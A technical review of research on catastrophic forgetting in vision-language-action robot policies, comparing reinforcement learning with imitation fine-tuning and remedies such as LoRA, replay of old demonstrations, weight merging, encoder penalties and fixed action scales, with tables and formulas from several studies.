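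Lack of data is a less convincing explanation for imitation's weaker results. The RL run used 51,200 attempts, but Hu and colleagues estimate that supervised training can get thousands of times more information from an episode than RL with a sparse reward does.

The test also covers only one suite, and the imitation run did not replay old demonstrations. Replay is a common remedy for forgetting, and *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* examines it with several amounts of stored data. The comparison by Hu and colleagues is therefore good evidence that RL causes less forgetting than imitation without such safeguards, but weak evidence about how RL compares with imitation that uses them.

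RL does not always preserve old skills. When the same team trained all of the VLA's weights instead of using LoRA, or replaced the VLA with a small network, the RL policy collapsed too.

### Rewarding the policy for resembling a demonstrator

The remaining comparison uses a form of RL in which the robot never attempts the task during training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this method, LifeLong-RFT, in *Towards Long-Lived Robots*. It takes a camera image and an instruction from a recorded demonstration, samples eight action chunks from the current policy, and scores each by how closely it resembles the demonstrator's chunk. GRPO then makes higher-scoring chunks more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely.

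The reward has three parts:

$$r = 0.7\,Q + 0.3\,C + 0.1\,F.$$

$Q$ is the share of action tokens that match the demonstrator's, position by position. $F$ is 1 if the tokens decode into a valid chunk and 0 if they do not. $C$ measures how close the decoded movement is to the demonstrated one, averaged over the $H$ time steps in the chunk:

$$C = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left(0.8\,e^{-5d_t} + 0.2\,g_t\right).$$

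$d_t$ is the average error in the arm's pose at step $t$, and $g_t$ is 1 if the gripper is in the right state (open or closed) and 0 otherwise. Suppose 6 of 10 tokens match, the pose error is 0.1 at every step, and the gripper is always in the right state. Then $Q$ is 0.6, $C$ is about 0.69, and the reward is about 0.73.

When the policy learned all the tasks in each LIBERO suite together, removing the movement term $C$ cut average success from 95.6% to 4.7%, while removing either of the other two terms lowered it by less than 3 points. An exact token match is probably too crude a signal, because a chunk scores the same whether it misses the demonstrator's token by one bin or by a hundred.

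LifeLong-RFT combines imitation and RL. It trains the policy toward the demonstrator's actions, using only scenes from demonstrations, but does so by adjusting the probabilities of actions that the policy itself proposed. If a demonstrated movement is very unlikely under the current policy, imitation raises its probability directly, whereas LifeLong-RFT rewards whichever of the eight samples came nearest. Because the reward is graded rather than sparse, eight different chunks will rarely earn exactly the same reward, so GRPO can learn from nearly every group.

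Liu, Li and colleagues tested the method with NORA-Long, a VLA that outputs action tokens. For each LIBERO suite, they first trained it on six tasks together, with 50 demonstrations per task. They then added four tasks one at a time, with 10 demonstrations each, and replayed five demonstrations of every earlier task. The tasks in the goal suite, which Hu and colleagues did not use, require different actions in the same scene. In the table, "success when learned" is the success rate on each task just after training on it, averaged over all tasks, and NBT follows the LIBERO formula.

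| Tasks | Success when learned: imitation (%) | Success when learned: LifeLong-RFT (%) | NBT: imitation | NBT: LifeLong-RFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, object | 84.8 | 96.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| LIBERO, spatial | 82.8 | 94.0 | 14.0 | 3.7 |
| LIBERO, goal | 72.8 | 92.4 | 25.2 | 3.1 |
| LIBERO, long-horizon | 61.0 | 74.2 | 17.3 | 12.8 |
| Physical robot, four tasks | 56.3 | 80.0 | 18.3 | 6.1 |

LifeLong-RFT learned more and forgot less than imitation in every row, so, unlike in the bowl experiment, better learning of the new tasks can't explain why imitation forgot more. The result also held for a second model, RoboBrain-X0, though less evenly. LifeLong-RFT reduced NBT from 16.1 to 1.5 on the object suite but only from 16.0 to 13.1 on the goal suite.

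The imitation baseline may still be weak. Under the same protocol, OpenVLA-OFT trained by imitation reached 90.2% on the goal suite when learning the tasks, compared with 72.8% for NORA-Long, and its NBT on the object suite was only 3.1. It forgot much more on long-horizon tasks, with an NBT of 31.4. In some of these suites, the choice of model therefore matters roughly as much as the training method.

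OpenVLA-OFT also provides a cross-check on the bowl experiment. On the spatial suite, its NBT after imitation was 9.4 in this study and 78.7 in Hu and colleagues' study. Some of the difference comes from the formulas, since LIBERO's tends to give lower numbers, but the protocol probably explains most of it. In this study, the model learned six of the ten tasks together and could replay a few old demonstrations, while in Hu and colleagues' study it learned every task in sequence without any replay.

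Liu, Li and colleagues publish the full grid of success rates for LifeLong-RFT, so its NBT can be calculated with Hu and colleagues' formula. It is 2.4 on the object suite, 7.8 on spatial, 3.8 on goal and 15.1 on long-horizon tasks. Success on one long-horizon task fell from 88% to 38% over the four later rounds, even with replay. Hu and colleagues found much less forgetting with ordinary RL on long-horizon tasks, where NBT was slightly negative. The studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but one possible cause is that LifeLong-RFT trains all the model's weights, without LoRA.

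The method also penalizes KL divergence from a reference policy, which the other two teams did not do. This penalty could explain some of the method's advantage, although its weight in the loss is only 0.001.

Every earlier task in this study's tests kept contributing data through replay, so the study doesn't measure what happens to skills that the policy never practices again. It does show that, with the same few old demonstrations, this kind of RL retained more than ordinary imitation did.

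### Familiar tasks in simulation

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. The exception is LifeLong-RFT's test on a physical robot arm, which learned to pick up a banana, put bread into a toaster, pull open a drawer and hang a decorative knot. Each success rate is based on 20 attempts, and success with the banana fell from 85% to 70% by the end, a difference of three attempts. None of the three studies tested an unpracticed skill on a physical robot after both kinds of fine-tuning.

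Most of the old tasks also resemble the new ones. Only the drawer test was designed around an unrelated skill, and it is the only one without published success rates. The success rate on that test may also have had little room to fall. Liu, Li and colleagues list OpenVLA at 35.6% on SimplerEnv's drawer tasks, so if Shenfeld and colleagues' policy started at a similar level, forgetting could have lowered its success rate by at most about 36 points.

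Finally, the policies could usually do the new tasks some of the time before RL began. Hu and colleagues chose such tasks for training so that RL would refine existing behavior instead of starting from nothing. According to the same list, OpenVLA could already pick up a can in SimplerEnv on 16.3% of attempts. RL can improve such a policy by making its successes more frequent, which may require only a small change to the policy. A task that demands a new kind of movement could require a much larger change, which might erase more of the old skills.

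*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that tests on tasks the base model already knows can make forgetting look milder than it is. The paper concerns vision-language models, which answer questions about images and do not control robots. Its own benchmark uses recent tasks that are less familiar to the model, and the results challenge the view that RL solves forgetting by itself. A robot version of this test would teach a policy a movement missing from its pretraining data, once by RL and once by imitation, and then check whether each resulting policy can still open a drawer.

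## Can imitation be made to forget as little?

On the tasks in a training sequence, imitation can forget about as little as RL if the trainer keeps some old demonstrations and mixes them into each new round. Some of the remedies that need no old data also help, but they have been tested on a smaller scale, and each has its own drawback.

### Imitation with no protection

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* finds that VLAs forget little when training includes stored data from old tasks. Liu, Kim and colleagues also trained π0 and GR00T N1.5 without such data, on the ten tasks of a LIBERO suite in turn. Forgetting, measured by NBT, was 69.6 points for π0 and 75.2 for GR00T on the object suite, and 56.2 and 75.8 on the long-horizon suite. LIBERO's formula includes the last task in the average. Without that task, the object-suite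 figures are about 77 for π0 and 84 for GR00T, close to the 78.7 that Hu and colleagues found when they replaced RL with imitation.

Neither LoRA nor freezing prevented this. The team trained π0's language model and action head through LoRA and its vision encoder in full. In GR00T, they froze the vision encoder and language model and trained only the action head, yet GR00T lost more than π0. An action head can evidently lose skills even when the network feeding it is unchanged.

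Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes weight changes, did little better. It lowered π0's NBT on the object suite to 60.8 but left GR00T's at 76.6. GR00T also learned the new tasks less well with it, reaching 82.6% success instead of 96.4%.

The imitation run of Hu and colleagues may have forgotten so much because it trained too hard on each task. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, tried gentler training by comparing four learning rates. They started from a π0 model that had learned 117 LIBERO tasks and taught it to put two mugs on two plates. With the lower rates, the policy kept more of its old skills but still lost them gradually, and it did worse at the new task when the objects moved or the background changed.

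### Replaying old demonstrations

Experience replay is the standard remedy for forgetting. After each task, the trainer stores a random sample of the recorded data and mixes it into all later training. Liu, Kim and colleagues stored individual time steps and drew half the training examples from the new task and half from the old ones. They tested three amounts of stored data on the two VLAs and on three small policies of 15 to 26 million parameters, whose vision and action parts started from random weights. The table gives NBT in points, averaged over the spatial, object and goal suites.

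| Policy | 20% of old data | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 58.3 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 1.6 | 18.4 | 74.7 |
| Small diffusion policy | 10.2 | 52.0 | 78.0 |
| Small transformer | 26.2 | 46.3 | 71.0 |
| Small vision transformer | 18.9 | 49.2 | 59.7 |

With 20% of the old data, the VLAs forgot almost nothing. Their advantage over the small policies was largest at 2%, or 100 time steps per task, roughly the length of one LIBERO demonstration. With ten time steps per task, every policy collapsed.

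The long-horizon suite is harder because its tasks take place in different scenes. With 2% of the old data, π0 had an NBT of 22.9 on this suite and GR00T had 52.5. With 20%, these fell to −6.8 and 5.9. A robot that learns very different jobs would probably need the larger amount.

Replay requires storage and uses half of each training batch for old tasks. π0 reached 58.6% on newly learned long-horizon tasks with replay and 64.4% without it. On the object suite, the drop was only about 1 point.

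These NBT scores at 20% are in the same range as those of sequential RL, which needed no old data. But Liu, Kim and colleagues tested only the tasks in the sequence, all of which had examples in the buffer. Their experiment doesn't show whether replay protects skills that have no examples in the buffer, and RL's high held-out success is most valuable for those skills.

### What pretraining contributes

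To find out why the VLAs did better, Liu, Kim and colleagues trained three versions of π0 that differed only in their starting weights. One was pretrained on images, text and robot data, one was pretrained on images and text alone, and one started from random weights. With 20% replay, all three had an NBT within 4 points of zero, but they differed in how well they initially learned each task. The average success rate was 86.3% with full pretraining, 89.9% without the robot data and 65.5% from random weights.

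With that much replay, model size alone seems to be enough to prevent forgetting. Among versions trained from random weights, NBT fell from 11.0 points for the smallest (about 17 million parameters) to −5.2 for the largest (about 650 million). Pretraining mattered more for retention as the buffer shrank. With ten time steps per task, the fully pretrained version still completed some of the early tasks some of the time, and it forgot less than the other two.

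### Lost access or lost knowledge?

To test whether forgotten skills are really lost, Liu, Kim and colleagues trained π0 with almost no replay, so that forgetting was severe. After the policy had learned one more task, they took its vision-language part and retrained on the earlier task with all the original demonstrations. The table gives the number of steps needed to regain the earlier peak performance, as a share of the steps in the original training.

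| Suite | π0 | Small transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 6.6% | 136% |
| Object | 6.7% | 180% |
| Goal | 6.2% | 33% |
| Long-horizon | 10.5% | 187% |

π0 recovered in about a tenth of the original time or less. The small transformer took longer than the first time in three of the four suites. Much of π0's forgetting therefore looks like lost access to a skill whose ingredients are still in the network.

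The policy may have relearned the old task quickly partly because it had practiced another task since first learning it, and LIBERO tasks resemble each other. Training a policy that had seen the later task but never the old one would separate the effect of memory from that of general practice. The recovery also has limited practical value, since a user who still has the demonstrations could have replayed them while training on the later task.

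The team also tested where in the network forgetting occurs. They combined the vision-language part from one stage of training with the action head from another and ran the hybrid on the older task. Replacing either part with its newer version lowered success, and replacing the vision-language part lowered it more in every suite. Some of that drop may come from combining parts that had not trained together. GR00T forgot just as badly even though its vision-language part never changed, so where forgetting occurs depends partly on which weights are updated.

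### Ten tasks on physical arms

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with two PiPER-X robot arms and four cameras. Operators recorded 500 demonstrations for each of five one-armed tasks (stacking bowls, hanging a cup, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box) and 300 for each of five two-armed tasks, such as folding a T-shirt and packing a bag into a box. They fine-tuned all the weights of π0.5, without LoRA, on each group of five in turn.

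They scored each attempt from 0 to 100. In the cup task, the robot earned a quarter of the points each for grasping the cup, bringing it to the peg, trying to hang it and leaving it on the rack. This partial credit makes the scores higher than success rates would be. The table gives the team's backward transfer converted to NBT, using Hu and colleagues' definition.

| Training | One-armed: final score | One-armed: NBT | Two-armed: final score | Two-armed: NBT |
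|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each task | 86.9 | | 88.0 | |
| All five tasks together | 82.6 | | 83.2 | |
| In sequence, no replay | 31.4 | 81.0 | 38.3 | 68.6 |
| In sequence, with replay | 97.2 | −1.5 | 97.2 | −1.9 |

Without replay, the policy ended with a score of 0 on hanging the cup, the second task it had learned. Zhu and colleagues conclude that real data cause more forgetting than simulation does. But the difference mostly disappears when the same formula is used to measure forgetting in both, since π0 lost about 77 points on LIBERO's simulated object suite. The physical test does add evidence that replay works with real cameras, real contact and cloth.

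It also worked with very little data. For the one-armed tasks, the buffer held 100 demonstrations divided among all the earlier tasks, so each had 25 when the fifth task began. A buffer a tenth of that size still kept NBT near zero. With the smallest buffer, which by the team's formula contains one demonstration of each old task, NBT was about 9. A complete demonstration covers every stage of a task, which may explain why it prevented forgetting much better than ten scattered time steps did in LIBERO.

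How often the policy saw old data also mattered. NBT was 21.1 when 5% of training batches came from the buffer, 8.8 at 10% and −1.5 at 20%. At 50%, performance on the old tasks improved, but the policy learned new ones less well. With replay, the team trained for 5,000 steps on each task after the first, 25% more than the 4,000 used without it, so that the new task still received about 4,000 steps.

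The finding that sequential training beat training on all tasks together may not be reliable. In the one-armed group, most of the gap comes from the button task, on which joint training scored 33.3 and sequential training with replay scored 100. The team lists a single random seed, so one unlucky run could have caused that difference.

A harder test alternated one-armed and two-armed tasks in a sequence of ten. The replay settings that had worked before led to severe losses on the two-armed tasks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that one-armed demonstrations train the policy to keep the other arm still. They raised the share of replay to 30% and drew two-armed examples twice as often as one-armed ones, which brought average NBT down to 2.7. A user would have to retune these settings for each new mix of tasks.

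Zhu and colleagues also suspect that VLAs look robust in LIBERO because their pretraining data often include LIBERO. But the version of π0 pretrained without robot data forgot almost nothing with 20% replay, which is evidence that this is not the full explanation.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Replay is impossible when the old data are private or lost. RETAIN, the method that Yadav and colleagues propose, can work without them. The trainer fine-tunes the policy by ordinary imitation and then averages the result with the base policy, weight by weight:

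$$\tilde{\theta} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}}.$$

Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ are the weights of the base and fine-tuned policies, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the change to keep. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.30 to 0.50 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the merged policy uses 0.40. To add another skill, the trainer fine-tunes the merged policy and merges again. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, each merge halves only the newest change, so earlier changes are not halved again.

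In the main tests, Yadav and colleagues used a Franka robot arm and a version of π0 pretrained on broad robot data. They taught it to wipe a whiteboard from 50 demonstrations and to put plates into a dish rack from 100, all recorded in one setting. They then tested the policy in three changed scenes per task, with new objects, backgrounds and camera angles, using one scene to choose $\alpha$ and the other two to measure the result. Ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA, freezing the language model and mixing in pretraining data all produced policies that scored about 70–80% in the original setting but averaged 30–50% in the changed scenes. In those scenes, RETAIN scored above 60% with the plates and close to 80% with the whiteboard. Each score comes from ten attempts with partial credit, so the smaller differences between methods are unreliable, but the gap between RETAIN and the rest is wide.

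The team also tested old skills, such as closing a drawer and putting a marker in a cup, and found that RETAIN did about as well as the base policy. They describe this as a test on 44 tasks, but their protocol lists 44 attempts over 17 instructions. With so few attempts, a 10-point difference between two policies could be chance. Still, the test is direct evidence from a physical robot that imitation can preserve skills outside the new task, which the replay studies did not measure.

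RETAIN did better still when the fine-tuning data included some pretraining data (20% of the mix on the real robot), but this requires keeping that data. Merging also depends on how much the base policy learned in pretraining. Its benefit in changed scenes grew as the base policy's training data increased from 20,000 episodes to 76,000 and then to a still larger collection. The benefit was smaller in LIBERO, where the base policy was trained on only 5,300 episodes.

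RETAIN requires tuning an extra setting, $\alpha$, on a changed scene. The best values ranged from 0.5 to 0.75 on the real robot and from 0.7 to 0.9 in LIBERO. If $\alpha$ was too low, the merged policy could barely do the new task. Averaging only the language model's weights worked about as well as averaging all the weights, so the user doesn't have to tune each part. When the team taught the two real tasks in sequence, RETAIN beat fine-tuning with pretraining data mixed in on both tasks, though this tested a sequence of only two skills.

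RETAIN works poorly with RL. It had the lowest average success of the protective methods that Hu and colleagues added to RL. Keeping half of each weight change preserved only 37% to 56% of plain RL's improvement over the starting policy, depending on the suite, and there was almost no forgetting to prevent. Imitation on a few narrow demonstrations probably changes the weights more than the task requires, so undoing part of the change does little harm.

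### Holding the vision encoder in place

Other methods protect the parts of the policy that came from the original vision-language model. Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Lock-In*, argue that the vision encoder needs protection most, because the rest of the policy relies on its features to locate objects. They add a penalty to the imitation loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\,\lVert \theta_v - \theta_v^{\text{pre}} \rVert_2^2,$$

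which grows as the encoder's weights $\theta_v$ move away from their pretrained values. The number $\lambda$ sets its strength.

The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 80 to 100 demonstrations per task and then moved the objects to places the demonstrations had not covered. Each method had 20 attempts.

| Protection | Moka pot onto stove (simulated) | Food onto plate (real robot) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on encoder changes | 16 | 15 |
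| Frozen encoder | 7 | 13 |
| No protection of the encoder | 4 | 9 |
| RETAIN | 10 | 14 |

The penalty clearly beat both freezing and no protection on the simulated task. On the real task, 20 attempts are too few to separate the first, second and last rows. The encoder probably has to adapt a little to a new scene, which would explain why a soft limit worked better than freezing. The comparison with RETAIN is less even, because the team fine-tuned all the weights for RETAIN but used LoRA for most of the network in their own method. They did not test old tasks, so the result concerns robustness more than forgetting. The penalty also adds a setting to tune, $\lambda$, and did not by itself keep the policy responsive to every kind of new instruction.

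*MAPS* describes a related alternative to freezing, which pulls the weights toward their pretrained values by a different amount in each module. *Actions as Language* addresses an earlier stage, when a vision-language model first learns to control a robot. It attributes the loss of reasoning and visual understanding at that stage to the mismatch between robot recordings and the internet data used in pretraining, and it reduces that mismatch by preparing the data differently before fine-tuning begins.

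### Keeping the action scale fixed

A policy can also lose a skill through a change outside its weights. Most VLAs output actions on a standard scale, and software converts them into physical movements. For each dimension, the usual conversion maps the 1st percentile of the recorded actions, $q_{01}$, to −1 and the 99th, $q_{99}$, to 1:

$$\tilde{a} = 2\,\frac{a - q_{01}}{q_{99} - q_{01}} - 1.$$

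Suppose a joint moves between −1 and 1 degree per step in one task and between −4 and 4 degrees in the next. An output of 0.5 means half a degree on the first task's scale and two degrees on the second's. If the trainer switches to the second scale, the old skill produces movements four times too large, even though no weight has changed.

*FAN* (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of setting the scale on the same two-arm platform, with identical replay in every run. It used two task orders for the one-armed tasks, two for the two-armed tasks, and ten attempts per score. The table shows averages over the four sequences. The last column compares the score on each later task, right after learning it, with the score of a policy trained on that task alone.

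| Action scale | Final score | NBT | Learning of later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task's own | 62.0 | 6.3 | −25.6 |
| First task's, throughout | 77.0 | −0.4 | −13.4 |
| Each task's own in training, first task's in use | 25.9 | 1.4 | −75.6 |
| Recomputed after each task | 59.0 | 22.7 | −12.7 |
| Fixed in advance (FAN) | 95.3 | −0.1 | +9.1 |

Recomputing the scale caused about 23 points of forgetting despite replay. The other poor choices mainly stopped the policy from learning new tasks well. Keeping the first task's scale caused no forgetting on average, but it worked only when that task involved a wide range of movement. When a one-armed sequence started with pressing a button instead of stacking bowls, the final score fell from 97.2 to 45.7.

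FAN sets the scale before the first task and never changes it. Operators record eight trajectories that cover the kinds of movement the robot will probably need, such as reaching, pushing and rotating, without using the future tasks or their objects. The user has to judge the range of movement well. When Hong and colleagues made it 2.5 times wider, the final score fell by about 24 points in both sequences they tested, because small but important differences between movements became hard to distinguish.

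All of these runs used replay, so they don't show how much a fixed scale would help by itself. Zhu and colleagues point out that, in their simulations, both Hu and colleagues and Liu, Kim and colleagues computed the scale from every task in the sequence before training began. A deployed robot would not have that information, so the low forgetting in those studies, with RL as well as with imitation, may depend partly on a scale that already suited the later tasks.

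## When does reinforcement learning damage a pretrained policy?

RL can erase a pretrained policy's skills as thoroughly as imitation can. Hu and colleagues found near-zero forgetting when they applied on-policy RL to a large pretrained model through LoRA, but the policy became almost useless when they removed either LoRA or the large model. Other teams have seen RL damage policies when rewards were sparse, or when early training never reached the situations in which the policy needed its old skills.

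### RL without LoRA, and on a small network

Hu and colleagues repeated their five-task spatial sequence twice, changing one thing each time. In the first run, GRPO updated all the weights of OpenVLA-OFT directly. In the second, they replaced the VLA with a convolutional network of about 12 million parameters, pretrained on 30 demonstrations. Both runs kept the original batch size, learning rate and number of attempts.

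| LIBERO, spatial | VLA with LoRA | VLA without LoRA | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success before RL (%) | 56.9 | 56.9 | 66.8 |
| Average success after RL (%) | 81.2 ± 0.4 | 7.3 ± 5.2 | 13.1 ± 0.9 |
| NBT | 0.3 ± 0.5 | 40.9 ± 11.8 | 11.4 ± 3.7 |
| Held-out success before RL (%) | 51.5 | 51.5 | 56.2 |
| Held-out success after RL (%) | 57.1 ± 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Both policies lost all of their held-out success, so RL did no better here than the imitation run, which kept 1.1%.

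Without LoRA, the policy forgot earlier tasks, and training on a task probably also left it slightly worse at that task. Its final success rates averaged 7.3% over five tasks, a total of 36.5 points, so the first four averaged at most 9.1%. That average had dropped by 40.9 points since the policy trained on those tasks, so it was between 41% and 50% right after training. The base policy averaged 56.9% across the five tasks. With imitation, by contrast, the policy learned each new task well before forgetting it.

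A lower learning rate might have prevented the collapse. Hu and colleagues took their settings from a recipe for LoRA, and a rate that suits LoRA's small matrices may be too high for training all seven billion weights. LifeLong-RFT, which rewards a policy for resembling a demonstrator, also trains all the weights and forgot much less, though replay and a small KL penalty helped. The run without LoRA shows that on-policy RL alone does not protect a policy, but not that RL on all the weights must fail.

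The small network is a less controlled test because it differs from OpenVLA-OFT in size, architecture and pretraining, any of which could have caused its collapse.

### Does the new task change weights that old tasks need?

Hu and colleagues attribute the large model's stability mainly to its size. To test this, they measured how far the updates for a new task fall on weights that matter for the old ones. Suppose the weights change by a small amount $\Delta$. If the policy was already near its best on the old tasks, their loss rises by about

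$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which has large entries for weights to which the old behavior is sensitive. RL moves the weights along the gradient $g$ of the new task's loss, so the damage depends on $g^{\top}Fg$. Dividing by the squared length of $g$ leaves a number that reflects only the direction of the update.

The full matrix would have billions of rows, so the team kept only its diagonal. The entry $f_d$ for weight $d$ is the average squared gradient of that weight on the pretraining tasks, divided by the largest such value in the network. They call the result the Fisher energy:

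$$E_F(g)=\frac{\sum_d f_d\,g_d^2}{\sum_d g_d^2}.$$

The energy ranges from 0, when the update changes only weights that the old tasks don't need, to 1, when it changes only the most important ones. In a network with two weights of importance 1 and 0.01, a gradient of (1, 10) mostly changes the unimportant weight, and its energy is 2/101, or about 0.02. A gradient of (1, 1) has an energy of about 0.5.

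The average importance value was 0.02 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.16 for the small network. If these values are comparable, updates of the same length should do about eight times as much harm in the small network. They may not be comparable, because each network's values are relative to its own most important weight, and one extreme value among billions of weights can make all the others look unimportant. The diagonal also ignores interactions between weights.

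Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger number of dimensions in a large network. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so a large network has many directions in which an update barely affects old skills. But the overlap is already about 0.0003 for 12 million parameters, compared with 0.00001 for seven billion, so random gradients would have barely affected the small network's old skills either. Gradients for related tasks are not random, since every task in this suite needs the same bowl and gripper.

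The run without LoRA is a stronger reason for caution. It used the same seven-billion-parameter model and still collapsed, so model size alone did not protect it. Fisher energy describes the direction of an update but not how far the weights move.

Model size does seem to help under other conditions. When Liu, Kim and colleagues trained versions of π0 from random weights by imitation with replay, the larger versions forgot less.

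### What LoRA changes about the update

LoRA restricts each layer's weight change to a small number of independent directions, which might explain the lack of forgetting. Hu and colleagues tested this by raising the LoRA rank from 32 to 512 and comparing the resulting weight changes with those of full fine-tuning.

Singular value decomposition splits a change $\Delta W$ in a weight matrix into independent directions, each with a size called a singular value. The effective rank is roughly the number of directions that account for a substantial share of the change. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values and measures the total size of the change.

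| Training | Effective rank: mean over layers | Effective rank: standard deviation over layers | Nuclear norm | NBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 27.5 | 5.7 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 303.4 | 89.3 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| All weights | 324.7 | 465.0 | 4.31 | 40.9 |

The rank-512 run rules out the simplest explanation, that a policy forgets because fine-tuning changes many directions in each layer. This run changed nearly as many as full fine-tuning did, yet the policy forgot almost nothing.

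Hu and colleagues point instead to the standard deviation, which measures how unevenly the layers changed. Without LoRA, a few layers changed in an extremely large number of directions while others changed in few, and the team suspects that the changes in those few layers overwrote what they had learned in pretraining. LoRA at rank 512 prevents this by limiting each layer to changes in at most 512 directions.

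A simpler explanation is that a large enough change to the weights may do damage whether or not it is spread evenly over the layers. Measured by the nuclear norm, full fine-tuning changed the weights about ten times as much as either LoRA run. It also changed the layers unevenly, so these three runs can't separate the two explanations. Full fine-tuning at a learning rate low enough to bring the nuclear norm down to LoRA's level would separate them. The policy's failure could also have caused the weight changes, because a policy that has started to fail collects different training data, which may push its weights further from their pretrained values.

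LoRA only slightly limits what a policy can learn through RL, because a sparse reward carries so little information that even rank-32 LoRA has more than enough parameters to store it.

### An earlier collapse, and a frozen backbone

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had found the same instability more than a year earlier in *Improving Vision-Language-Action Model with Online Reinforcement Learning*. They attached a small new action head to BLIP-2, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, and trained the combined model by imitation on 25 tasks from Meta-World, a simulated benchmark for a robot arm. They then used PPO with a sparse reward to teach it new tasks one by one, such as opening a door that looks different. When PPO trained the whole model, the success rate fell during training on four of five tasks. Freezing the vision-language part and training only the action head prevented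 this.

iRe-VLA alternates between two stages. RL first trains the action head alone on a new task. The whole model then learns by imitation from the original demonstrations and the successful attempts from RL. For comparison, another copy of the model was trained with standard PPO, with the original demonstrations replayed after each task.

| Meta-World tasks | Imitation only (%) | PPO with replay (%) | iRe-VLA (%) |
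|---|---|---|---|
| The 25 original tasks | 83 | 69 | 83 |
| Five new tasks, trained with RL | 41 | 35 | 89 |
| Ten tasks never trained | 51 | 39 | 80 |

PPO made the policy worse on all three groups of tasks, even with replay. In a simulated kitchen, it lowered success on six of seven tasks. Guo and colleagues think noisy RL gradients damaged the pretrained representations. Freezing those representations helped, which fits this explanation, but the team did not examine them directly.

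Freezing the backbone doesn't explain why iRe-VLA kept its original skills, though. The iRe-VLA paper warns that the RL stage can cause forgetting even with a frozen backbone, and the second stage uses old demonstrations to repair this. GR00T lost performance under imitation even though only its action head was trained, which makes the warning more credible.

LoRA may not have helped here either. Guo and colleagues used it for the vision-language part of their model, so if the unfrozen RL runs did the same, they collapsed despite it. PPO doesn't obviously explain the collapse, since Liu and colleagues improved OpenVLA with PPO and rank-32 LoRA. Pretraining is a likelier explanation, because the BLIP-2 policy had learned robot control from 1,250 demonstrations and its action head started from random weights.

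### Sparse rewards and flow-matching policies

Hu and colleagues found that VLAs with diffusion-type heads, which turn noise into actions, often required tighter constraints in RL, such as a lower LoRA rank. They suspect that these flexible heads drift more easily from the original policy, but leave a systematic test to future work. By contrast, a LoRA rank of 512 did not harm OpenVLA-OFT.

Pan, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *SA-VLA*, used π0.5, a flow-matching model, to study the problem. They froze its vision-language backbone and trained the rest with PPO in simulated scenes from LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO that alters the test conditions. Their scenes had shifted cameras and changed starting positions. They gave some versions of the policy features from a second network that infers a scene's three-dimensional layout from several views.

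| Policy | Success in altered scenes (%) |
|---|---|
| π0.5, imitation only | 81.00 |
| With spatial features, imitation only | 83.25 |
| With spatial features, RL with sparse reward | 77.50 |
| With spatial features, RL with dense reward | 83.00 |
| With spatial features, RL with dense reward and guided noise | 83.75 |

The dense reward, unlike the sparse one, arrived at every step and measured progress:

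$$r_t=\lambda\,(d_{t-1}-d_t).$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance from the gripper to the object while the robot reaches, and from the object to its destination while the robot carries it. Once the object is in place, the sign flips and the robot earns reward for moving its gripper away. The guided noise is random variation in the actions. Its size depends on the spatial features but never falls below a set minimum, so the policy keeps exploring.

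Pan and colleagues argue that sparse rewards weaken the model's spatial understanding because they give the policy little information about which movement mattered. The policy then learns to rely on visual shortcuts that happened to precede success, and these fail when the camera moves. This is an interpretation of the success rates, because they did not test spatial understanding separately. If they are right, the damage must have occurred outside the backbone, which was frozen.

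The size of the effect depends on the baseline. Pan and colleagues compare sparse-reward RL with plain π0.5, which gives a loss of 3.5 points. Compared with the policy that has the same spatial features but no RL, a fairer baseline, the loss is 5.75 points. With two seeds of 400 attempts each, the margin of error on such a difference is about 4 points, so only the second loss exceeds it. Even the full method gained just half a point from RL over the fairer baseline, so dense rewards may have prevented damage without adding a measurable benefit.

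RL on flow-matching models can work much better than this, as it did for π0 in simulated tests by Chen and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues.

### Skills that early training never reaches

RL researchers had studied the same problem before VLAs, in smaller networks. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, divide a task into situations close to the start, which the policy meets immediately, and situations far from it, which the policy reaches only after mastering the close ones. Suppose a robot can already pick up an object but can't open a drawer, and its new task is to open a drawer and pick up what is inside. At first it practices only with the drawer. The updates from that practice also change how the network picks things up, and nothing corrects the change because the robot isn't reaching the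 object yet. By the time it can open the drawer, it may have forgotten how to grasp.

In one experiment, a simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, all in one attempt. The pretrained policy could do the last two stages but not the first two. With ordinary RL fine-tuning, it learned no faster than a network starting from random weights. After 100,000 steps, its success rate at pushing the object around the wall had fallen to zero, although it still assigned high probability to some of the right movements. It eventually relearned that stage with a different solution.

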